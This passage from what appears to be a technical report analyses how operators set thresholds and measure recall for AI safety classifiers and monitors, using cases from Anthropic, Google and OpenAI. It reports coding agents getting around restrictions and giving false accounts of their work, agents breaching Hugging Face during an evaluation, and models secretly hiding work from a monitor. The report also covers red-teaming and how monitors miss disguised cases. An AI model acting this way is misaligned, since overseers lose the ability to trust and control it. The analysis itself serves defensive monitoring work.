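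This is encouraging, but one successful attack is very little data. If the final system were as vulnerable per query as the rebuilt older one, red-teamers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty rules and half of the questions had also changed. No participant in the bounty programme fully broke the cascade that included an LLM screen, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

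Red-teaming measures how much work it takes to defeat a classifier, which is useful to know when attackers are persistent. It doesn't measure recall, which also depends on how many people try and how skilled they are.

### Google's weights for Gemini

Most operators don't publish how they weigh the two kinds of error, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini, Google's LLM, for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google deployed. These probes classify prompts rather than outputs, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same.

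They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to misses and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives, such as legitimate questions about past security breaches. The data for setting thresholds contained no hard negatives, so each threshold minimized

50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate

It may look as if Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, not to individual errors, and there are far more harmless prompts than attacks. In the cost formula used earlier, the weight on the miss rate is b × M and the weight on the false positive rate is (1 − b) × A, so

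M / A = (5 / 50) × (1 − b) / b

The implied cost ratio is about 1,000 if 0.01% of prompts are attacks, but only about 10 if 1% are. The paper cites the rarity of attacks as one reason for the high weight on ordinary prompts but doesn't give a base rate, so readers can't work out which ratio Google had in mind.

Kramár and colleagues at first gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. They changed it because miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they selected, the results were:

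| Weight on misses | False positive rate on ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Attacks disguised by an LLM missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 39.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

Among a million prompts that include 100 short attacks, the change would add about 4,900 false alarms and catch about eight more attacks, or roughly 600 false alarms per additional attack caught. The researchers judged this worthwhile from the error rates, without first estimating any costs. This is a reasonable way to find out what one is willing to accept, but it means the weights reflect a judgement and are not independent evidence about costs.

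A threshold chosen on short prompts could also fail badly on long ones. One probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary prompts near Gemini's maximum length. Another missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The selected probe, which was designed to avoid this problem, had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a miss rate of 3% on long prompts.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to an LLM. Unlike Anthropic's screen, the probe can therefore flag a prompt without the LLM. The combined system had a lower weighted error than the LLM alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it used the LLM on fewer than a tenth of prompts.

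### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user got a notice. Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It said that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

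A softer response like this changes two of the four costs in the cost matrix. It lowers the cost of a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer. It can also raise the cost of a catch, because the weaker model may give an attacker some help. Suppose a refusal costs a legitimate user $50, a miss costs $10,000 and a refusal prevents all the harm. The threshold is then about 0.5%. If a fallback costs the user only $5 but leaves $2,000 of the harm in place, the threshold is

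5 / (5 + 8,000) ≈ 0.06%

The operator should then flag requests that are only about an eighth as likely to be unsafe. This may help explain why Anthropic was willing to divert so many harmless requests. The argument holds only if the weaker model is much less dangerous, so Anthropic would have to reconsider it with each new fallback model.

Outside tests show how many blocked questions a fallback model can answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports two scores that the evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, counted, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions, which Opus then answered correctly. A user would hardly have noticed a difference on these questions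 with fallback enabled, but would have lost more than a third of the answers without it.

When a classifier raised an alarm on Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps switched to a fallback automatically, but developers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The same false alarm can therefore have very different consequences depending on how someone uses the model.

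Exam questions probably understate how much a fallback lowers performance on difficult work, where Fable 5 is most useful. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks in which Opus took over. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

A fallback has drawbacks besides a weaker answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which describes the rules for the later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious.

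### Sessions, requests and groups of users

The 5% for Fable 5 and the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers are not directly comparable, because Fable's classifiers cover more topics and its figure counts sessions rather than requests. If flags are independent, the earlier formula for repeated checks converts between the two units. At 0.05% per request, about 1% of sessions with 20 requests would contain a flag. Conversely, if 5% of such sessions contained a flag, about 0.26% of requests would be flagged.

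Flags within a session are unlikely to be independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. The share of sessions with a flag therefore isn't enough to work out the share of requests flagged. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a flag and each session has 20 requests, the share of requests flagged could be anywhere from 0.25%, with one flag in each of the 50 sessions, to 5%, with every request in them flagged.

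As in the earlier example of the chemists, the average also hides differences between users. The outside tests, which presumably consisted of harmless questions, had these rates:

| Test | Share of tasks refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly economically useful tasks | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
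| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These rates are compatible with Anthropic's average. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions and all of those sessions contained a flag, while only 1% of other sessions did, the overall rate would be just under 5%. Most users would rarely notice the classifiers, while the specialists could hardly use the model for their work.

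Anthropic now lets cybersecurity professionals and life-science organizations apply for access with fewer restrictions. It also considers how much it trusts an account. This makes sense under the cost theory, since unsafe requests should be less common among verified professionals and false alarms harm them more. Both are reasons for a higher threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in August

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a classifier update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered one.

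The update narrowed what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", the content that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely benign. Anthropic attributes this to the new version being better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, and says it verified that this version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content.

Anthropic didn't publish recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction in fallbacks came from better ranking. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic could distinguish between the two explanations by publishing the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that each version flags. If recall is about the same and fallbacks are down 85%, the new classifier is clearly better.

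Anthropic seems to estimate false positive rates internally. Its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 says the rates are lowest for the biology, distillation and LLM-development classifiers, but gives no numbers. Anthropic charges users for requests that these classifiers stop before any output, but not for requests that the cybersecurity classifiers stop at that point.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

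The systems at Anthropic and Google protect against misuse by users. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own employees use, to check whether the agents misbehave. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) summarizes what the company disclosed in March. The monitor is an LLM, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of the run, and serious cases go to human investigators.

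In about five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's tests. That is about seven a day, or 0.005% of runs if there were 20 million. No conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

The number of moderate alerts isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehaved. OpenAI classifies three kinds of behaviour as common, meaning less than 1% of traffic: getting around restrictions, giving users false accounts of what the agent did, and concealing uncertainty. Even if these occurred in only 0.1% of runs, that would be 20,000 of the 20 million runs, far more than the number of moderate alerts. The number of alerts depends heavily on the threshold OpenAI sets between levels of severity, and Shapiro's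 summary doesn't explain how OpenAI chose it.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, and it found others that they hadn't. But employees mostly report what they notice, so this tests recall on conspicuous cases. Even for those, if there had been 20 reports, for example, catching all of them would be compatible with a true recall of 86%. The monitor also caught every case in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy. The company acknowledges that it can't yet quantify the monitor's miss rate on real traffic.

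Less than 0.1% of the coding agents' traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but in 20 million runs that could be up to 20,000 runs, 20 times the number of moderate alerts. This gap could matter a good deal if unusual set-ups are more likely to produce serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI plans to have the monitor block dangerous actions before an agent carries them out. Catching a dangerous action would then prevent more harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a false alarm would interrupt an employee's work instead of taking up an investigator's time, which may be a reason to raise it. The threshold that suits the current system may therefore be wrong for the new one.

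### Alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after at least one monitor had raised an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw in late May that models were reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been closed, and that OpenAI did not stop the evaluation after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

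According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July, 11 days after the June alert, and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach by then.

Someone who evaluated the monitoring tool by itself would count the June alert as a catch. For the company as a whole it was closer to a miss, because the harm happened anyway. What matters to the operator is

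share of harm prevented = share of runs monitored × recall × share of catches that lead to an effective response

This simple version assumes that unsafe runs are equally harmful and equally likely to be monitored. If a company monitors 99% of runs, its classifier has a recall of 90%, and it responds in time to half of the alerts, it prevents about 45% of the harm. Improving the classifier could add at most five percentage points, while responding to every alert in time would double the figure.

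OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This suggests that the problem lay partly in where OpenAI applied its monitoring. Judging the guardrails also requires knowing how many harmless evaluation runs they would flag, since almost any monitor would flag an attack on this scale at a low enough threshold. That number is particularly important for cybersecurity evaluations, where agents are supposed to look for weaknesses.

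According to the report, OpenAI will monitor more of the agents' reasoning, improve alerting and further centralize its response to incidents. OpenAI also says in its public statement that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents. The March figures covered only the employees' coding agents, so the 0.1% gap in monitoring does not apply to all of the company's agent activity.

### What flag rates imply about costs

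A flag rate can still reveal something about the costs an operator assumes. Let g be the flag rate and b the base rate, with g greater than b. In N outputs there can be at most N × b catches, so there must be at least N × (g − b) false alarms. If the operator uses the classifier because its catches are worth more than its false alarms, the cost ratio k must satisfy

k ≥ (g − b) / b

The results depend mainly on the base rate, which none of these companies has published:

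| Flag rate | Lowest cost ratio if 1 in 10,000 is unsafe | Lowest cost ratio if 1 in a million is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of queries (Constitutional Classifiers) | 4 | 499 |
| 5% of sessions (Fable 5, upper limit) | 499 | 49,999 |

The unit of cost is one wrongful refusal in the first row and one session with an unnecessary fallback in the second. These minimums are low for harms as serious as help with a biological weapon, so both policies are easy to justify if the classifiers catch most of what they are meant to. If they catch less, the minimums rise. The minimums could be overestimates if a classifier also deters people from trying.

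The flag rate alone does not set an upper limit on the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. An operator who chooses not to flag everything must believe that the resulting misses cost less than the false alarms avoided. Calculating a limit from that choice requires an estimate of the number of misses, and that takes labels for outputs the classifier did not flag.

False alarms about OpenAI's coding agents mainly take up the time of the people who investigate them. If each of the 1,000 moderate alerts took an hour to investigate, the work over five months would amount to a little more than one full-time job. A company that believed a single miss could be disastrous would have good reason to investigate many more runs. The number of alerts therefore probably depends more on how OpenAI defines moderate severity than on a calculation of the harm from misses.

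Operators also hear much more about false positives than about misses. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its classifiers wrongly blocked, and people who needed an answer have good reason to do so. Someone who gets dangerous help won't report the miss. An operator who adjusts the threshold mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, even if misses do as much harm as before.

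## How unsafe outputs are found and labelled

Developers need labelled unsafe outputs to train a classifier, set its threshold and measure its recall, but real traffic contains very few. If 0.01% of outputs are unsafe, a reviewer who labels random outputs at five minutes each needs about 830 hours, on average, to find one. Developers therefore get their examples in other ways, each of which favours some kinds of unsafe output over others.

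### Examples written from a policy

A developer with no unsafe outputs can ask an LLM to write some. Martin and Roger built a cybersecurity dataset this way. They took a model trained to comply with every request and gave it a policy on what to block and what to allow. The model generated 10 users and 200 situations, half of them harmful, and wrote 53,333 short dialogues. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the dialogues, and filtering by grade left 46,623.

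Generating dialogues with a model provides as many unsafe examples as safe ones at little cost. But the model was instructed to avoid grey areas when inventing situations, and the filter removed about one dialogue in eight, probably including many borderline ones. The resulting training data contain few of the hard negatives that cause false alarms in practice.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, show how much synthetic data helped an early OpenAI moderation classifier. They measured average precision on real traffic after training on three sets of data, each of which included the one before:

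| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 examples from real traffic added | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped most with hateful content, where the developers had designed them to correct earlier versions' tendency to treat the mere mention of some groups as hateful. These examples paired the same insults with people and with objects. For self-harm, nearly all of the improvement came from real traffic. When Markov and colleagues added twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and took each label from what the prompt had asked for, the classifier got worse.

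### Searching real traffic

Random samples contain few real examples of unsafe content. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. They therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. Each batch combined a random sample, outputs that scored above a threshold, and outputs with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

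They compared active learning with purely random selection over three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning contained some kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, so 6,000 labels would yield about 40 examples with active learning and about two with random selection.

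Active learning finds more unsafe outputs of the kinds the classifier already partly detects. An unsafe output with a very low score can enter the training data only through the random part of the batch, which is the least productive part. The usual definition of uncertainty also works poorly for rare, serious errors. An operator with a cost ratio of 1,000 has to decide about outputs with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and would learn little about them from labels for outputs scored near 50%.

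### People who try to break the classifier

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they pay people to find unsafe outputs that the classifier misses and then train it on those outputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a deliberately simple task. An LLM received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury to anyone. The LLM then tried again, up to 100 times.

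After a false alarm, this system only has to make one more attempt, so the classifier could reject a great deal. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged. People compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the filtered sentences' win rate had to be at least 48%, where a 50% win rate means no difference. The resulting thresholds were about 0.2%. The classifiers flagged roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, which few chatbot operators could accept if each flag meant a refusal.

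The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the results of each. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those descriptions. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

| Average time to find one failure | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
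|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

On ordinary stories, the final classifier showed no improvement over the original. Each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 examples. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even this unusually large test couldn't have detected whether the rate had halved.

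The time to find a failure is a more sensitive measure, but it depends on who is searching. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. Researchers on the team used the same tool with different strategies and found more blatant failures. In a 2022 retrospective, Redwood Research wrote that it had originally aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen short.

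Examples from human adversaries reflect what people can think of in an hour or so. As with the red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, a developer can't use these examples to estimate recall on real traffic.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled outputs

Many operators have some labelled unsafe outputs that users reported or an earlier classifier caught. Nobody has checked the rest of the traffic, which contains an unknown number of unsafe outputs. The simplest approach is to treat all unlabelled outputs as safe and train a classifier to separate the two groups.

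Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, prove that this works better than one might expect, under one condition. The labelled examples have to be a random sample of all unsafe outputs. Let f be the probability that an output is unsafe, g the probability that it has a label, and c the share of unsafe outputs with labels. An output has a label only if it is unsafe and somebody labelled it, and the chance of the latter is c for every unsafe output. So

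g = f × c

A classifier trained on labelled and unlabelled outputs learns g. Since c is constant, g ranks outputs in the same order as f, but its probabilities are too low. If 30 of the 100 unsafe outputs in the running example have labels, c is 0.3, and an output with a 10% chance of being unsafe gets a score of 3%. An operator who wants a threshold of 0.1% on the true probability should set the threshold on g at 0.03%.

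Elkan and Noto estimate c, the share of unsafe outputs that have labels, by averaging the classifier's scores over labelled examples kept out of training. In an artificial test where c was 0.2, they got an estimate of 0.193 from twenty such examples. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can then estimate it by dividing the share of all outputs that have labels by c.

The estimate also depends on a condition that rarely holds for AI outputs. Elkan and Noto's derivation takes f to be 1 for every labelled example, which means that a perfect classifier would give each one a 100% probability of being unsafe. The example classifier's probabilities are much lower, since only 10.7% of its flags are correct even at the strict threshold. If its scores distinguish only the four groups of outputs created by the three thresholds, the average f among unsafe outputs is about 6.5%. The estimate of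 c would then be about 0.02 instead of 0.3, and the estimated base rate would be 0.15%, about 15 times too high.

Missing labels also distort test results. At the strict threshold, the example classifier flags 560 outputs, of which 60 are unsafe. If only 30% of unsafe outputs have labels, about 18 of the flags count as correct, and the measured precision is 3.2%. Dividing by c, here 0.3, restores the true 10.7%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct ROC and precision-recall curves in a similar way if the developer knows how common positives are among the unlabelled examples.

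### When only detected cases have labels

Labelled unsafe outputs are hardly ever a random sample. User reports come mostly from people who were hurt or offended by an answer, so they include many insults and few weapon instructions. Flags from an earlier classifier contain what that classifier could recognise. In both cases the chance of getting a label differs between outputs. If e is that chance for a particular kind of unsafe output, the classifier learns

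g = f × e

and the ranking no longer survives. Suppose an earlier classifier caught 90% of openly worded unsafe outputs and 5% of disguised ones, and reviewers labelled only what it flagged. An openly worded output with a 10% chance of being unsafe gets a score of 9%. A disguised one with an 80% chance gets 4%. The new classifier ranks the more dangerous output lower, because its training data presented most disguised unsafe outputs as safe.

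Testing the new classifier on the same labels would not reveal the problem. Suppose 80 of the 100 unsafe outputs are openly worded and 20 are disguised. The earlier classifier caught 72 openly worded outputs and one disguised output, and only these 73 have labels. If the new classifier catches 95% of the openly worded outputs and 10% of the disguised ones, its recall is 94% on the labelled cases but 78% on all 100. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (Claesen, 2015) proposes a way to estimate any such metric without labelled negatives, but it too assumes that the known positives are a random sample.

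Researchers sometimes have to select positives by whether a model can detect them. One of Martin and Roger's tests uses records of models that secretly solve a maths problem while answering a biology question. They removed the records in which Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't detect the maths even when shown both problems. This is sensible, since a monitor can't detect what leaves no trace, but recall measured on the remaining records doesn't cover the best-hidden cases.

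Statisticians call e the propensity score. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing corrections either require an estimate of this score for each example or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise. No correction can recover a kind of unsafe output that never gets a label. The operator can avoid this problem by also labelling some unflagged outputs, chosen at random with known probabilities.

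### How hard misses are to count

Labelling unflagged outputs is also the only direct way to measure recall on real traffic, but it takes a very large number of labels. At the middle threshold of the running example, there are 20 unsafe outputs among about 995,000 unflagged ones, or one in 50,000. A reviewer who labels 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs will find 0.2 unsafe ones on average, and has an 82% chance of finding none.

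Finding none still provides an upper limit. Let m be the share of unflagged outputs that are unsafe and n the number labelled. By the same calculation that gave the sample size for a cap on false alarms, the operator can say with 95% confidence that

m ≤ 3 / n

With 10,000 labels, the upper limit is 0.03%, or about 300 misses. The operator knows of 80 catches, so recall is at least 80 / 380, or 21%, compared with a true recall of 80%.

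To show that recall is at least 50%, the operator would have to label about 37,300 unflagged outputs and find none unsafe. At five minutes each, this would take about 3,100 hours. The attempt could still fail by chance, because if the classifier had missed 20 unsafe outputs in the traffic, the probability of finding none of them in such a sample would be only 47%.

### Sampling by score

An operator can find more misses with the same number of labels by concentrating on outputs that scored just below the threshold. To get an unbiased estimate, each unsafe output found has to count for all the outputs it represents. If πᵢ is the probability with which the operator selected output i, then

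estimated misses = Σ 1 / πᵢ, summed over the unsafe outputs found

In the example, about 45,000 outputs score between the loose and middle thresholds, and 15 of them are unsafe. If the operator uses 9,000 of the 10,000 labels there, the expected number of unsafe outputs found rises from 0.2 to 3. Each one found counts as five misses, because one in five outputs in that range is labelled. Random sampling would need about 150,000 labels to find as many.

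The other 1,000 labels go to the roughly 950,000 outputs with the lowest scores, which contain the remaining five unsafe outputs. The audit will almost certainly find none of these. In that case, the 3 / n rule gives an upper limit of 2,850 misses in that group, whereas the random audit had limited the total to 300. Sampling by score gives a much better estimate of the misses that scored just below the threshold. It is worse at ruling out a large group of unsafe outputs with very low scores, which may well be the ones that worry the operator most.

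Ziegler and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how often their complete system would produce an injury. A plain count of accepted sentences would underrepresent prompts whose sentences were often rejected, so they weighted each prompt by one divided by its acceptance rate. The weights ranged from 1 to 100. For the final classifier, they estimated 2.2 injuries per 100,000 stories, with a 95% interval from 0 to 5.6. They warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test may have missed a few failures with high weights.

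### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from a test in which none occurs. They use the fact that an LLM's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal in every test may still have a small probability p of getting a harmful answer. The developer can estimate p by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly.

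The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in n has a probability of p or higher. Jones and colleagues convert p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for large n, the relationship is a straight line:

ln(1 / n) = a × ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.9, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should get a harmful answer about 2% of the time.

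In tests on Claude models with requests about dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast may still be useful to an operator who has found no misses.

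An operator could in principle forecast a classifier's misses in the same way, by counting only unsafe answers that the classifier passes, though Jones and colleagues didn't test this. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same population as test prompts. Most of their tests tracked the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but covers only some harmful answers.

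Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise such stand-ins and estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from it and reweight them. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

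They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests without this method. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its most predictable answer. Another LLM judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless.

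### Training on another kind of harm

A developer who has no labels for one kind of unsafe output may have plenty for another. Martin and Roger trained a Qwen model on conversations labelled for cybersecurity harm, then tested how well it recognised unrequested dangerous actions in records of AI agents. This training improved AUROC by 75% as much as training on agent records did.

Cybersecurity conversations were also useful as a supplement to agent records, and adding them kept improving the monitor even at a ratio of 14 to 1. Closeness of subject mattered, since cybersecurity data transferred to the agent records better than chemical weapons data or film reviews did.

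The trained models sometimes followed patterns learned in training instead of the prompt. In one such failure, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", a model trained to flag only cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. In another, which they call "sticking", a trained model asked whether the user was French kept answering yes to harmful cybersecurity requests. If an operator changes its policy, the classifier could still enforce the old one.

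Further training on general instructions largely removed both failures. When the developers mixed classification examples with general instructions, the classification examples had little effect, because each one trained the model on a single token, while an ordinary answer in their data had about 4,000. Training on classification first and general instructions afterwards preserved most of the benefit of the classification training.

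Martin and Roger also tried training a classifier without labels. They had the model classify each example after reasoning at length, then trained it to give the same answers without reasoning first, and repeated this with the improved model. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on correct labels. This method can't fix errors that the model makes consistently even after reasoning, because those errors end up in its training labels.

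All of these experiments used one family of models, and the results measure how well the monitors rank outputs. The tests on unfamiliar tools and domains showed that the developer would still have to set a new threshold.

### When labellers disagree

So far this report has assumed that every label is correct. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label every test example and sent disagreements to a more trusted auditor. The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary examples and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Some adversarial examples are hard to label under any definition. In one, a woman dies, meets her mother in the afterlife, and then sees her father there too. Readers have to decide whether the father's appearance reveals a new death.

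Flagged outputs probably resemble the adversarial examples more than the ordinary ones, because the classifier selects whatever looks suspicious. If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 10.2% means that each is wrong about 5.4% of the time. Let P be the true precision, u the share of unsafe outputs that labellers call safe, and s the share of safe outputs that they call unsafe. Then

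measured precision = P × (1 − u) + (1 − P) × s

With both labelling error rates at 5.4%, the strict threshold's precision appears to be 15.0% instead of 10.7%, and the middle threshold's appears to be 6.8% instead of 1.6%. The errors inflate precision more when the true precision is lower, because nearly all flagged outputs are then safe, and each one mislabelled as unsafe counts as a catch. An operator who trusts the 6.8% figure would expect about 14 false alarms per catch at the middle threshold, when the real number is over 60.

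If three labellers vote and their errors are independent, the error rate falls to about 0.8% and the middle threshold's measured precision falls to 2.4%. Voting helps much less when the policy is unclear, because labellers who misread it the same way make the same mistakes. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to discuss disputed cases and rewrote their instructions afterwards.

The effect on an audit of unflagged outputs is even larger. If a labeller wrongly calls one safe output in a thousand unsafe, an audit of 10,000 outputs produces, on average, ten false finds and 0.2 real ones. The operator can correct this by checking the finds again, which takes little work. Unsafe outputs that the labeller called safe are much harder to recover, because they are mixed in with thousands of safe ones.

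Because unsafe outputs are rare, checking randomly chosen labels, like measuring accuracy, reveals little about errors on them. For each kind of content, Markov and colleagues instead audited ten examples that labellers had called undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels of the other. If an audit found that more than 30% of the labels a model disagreed with were wrong, people relabelled all the examples in dispute. This check can miss a mistake that labellers make consistently, because both models learn it.

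## When outputs change in response to the classifier

Every rule for setting a threshold that weighs misses takes recall from a test and applies it in deployment. This works only under an assumption called stationarity, which for an output classifier means that the distribution of scores among unsafe outputs stays fixed. If S is an output's score, then for every threshold t,

share of unsafe outputs with S ≥ t in deployment = share of unsafe outputs with S ≥ t in the test

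Each side is the recall at t, so recall is the same in the test and in deployment. The false positive rate is also the same if the same assumption holds for safe outputs. If both assumptions hold, the ROC curve from the test also applies in deployment.

Stationarity fails easily because "unsafe" covers many kinds of output. Suppose type j makes up a share wⱼ of unsafe outputs, and the classifier catches a share rⱼ of that type. Then

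recall = Σ wⱼ × rⱼ, summed over the types

Recall therefore falls when the hard types become more common, even if the classifier is as good at each type as before.

### Four kinds of change

A new base rate is the easiest change to handle. It doesn't strictly break stationarity, because unsafe outputs look the same as before and only their number changes. Precision and the probability behind each score do change, and the operator can fix the probabilities with the odds correction. In principle, the operator can even find the new base rate b without labels. If the classifier flags a share g of all outputs, with recall r and false positive rate f, then

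b = (g − f) / (r − f)

The strict threshold in the running example flags about 560 of a million outputs. If that number rises to 860, the formula gives a base rate of 0.06%, six times the old rate. But a rise in the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.08% would produce the same number of flags. The operator can tell which rate changed by reading the flagged outputs, since about 360 are unsafe if the base rate rose and about 60 if the false positive rate did.

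New users or tools change what safe and unsafe outputs look like, as in the tests with unfamiliar tools. Because nearly all of the new traffic is safe, a sample of it is enough to set a threshold that restores the false positive rate. Measuring recall requires labelled unsafe outputs from the new traffic.

An updated model may answer the same prompts differently. Gao treats monitors that become outdated after a model update as a separate problem. The developer at least knows the date of the update. Before release, they can run a fixed set of prompts through both versions, label the answers and compare the monitor's recall on each. A probe may need retraining as well as a new threshold, because it reads the model's activations, which may differ in the new version.

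Adaptation is a change in outputs that the classifier causes, by its presence or its decisions. With the right data, a single correction can be enough for each of the other changes. But correcting for adaptation produces a different classifier, and the outputs may then change again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that methods for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

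To tell whether outputs changed in response to the classifier, an operator needs to compare groups that differ only in how the classifier is used. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with the classifier's flags in the training signal and one without. To test whether users adapt, the operator could record the classifier's flags without acting on them for a random group of users, though this lets harmful answers through.

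### Adaptation without intent

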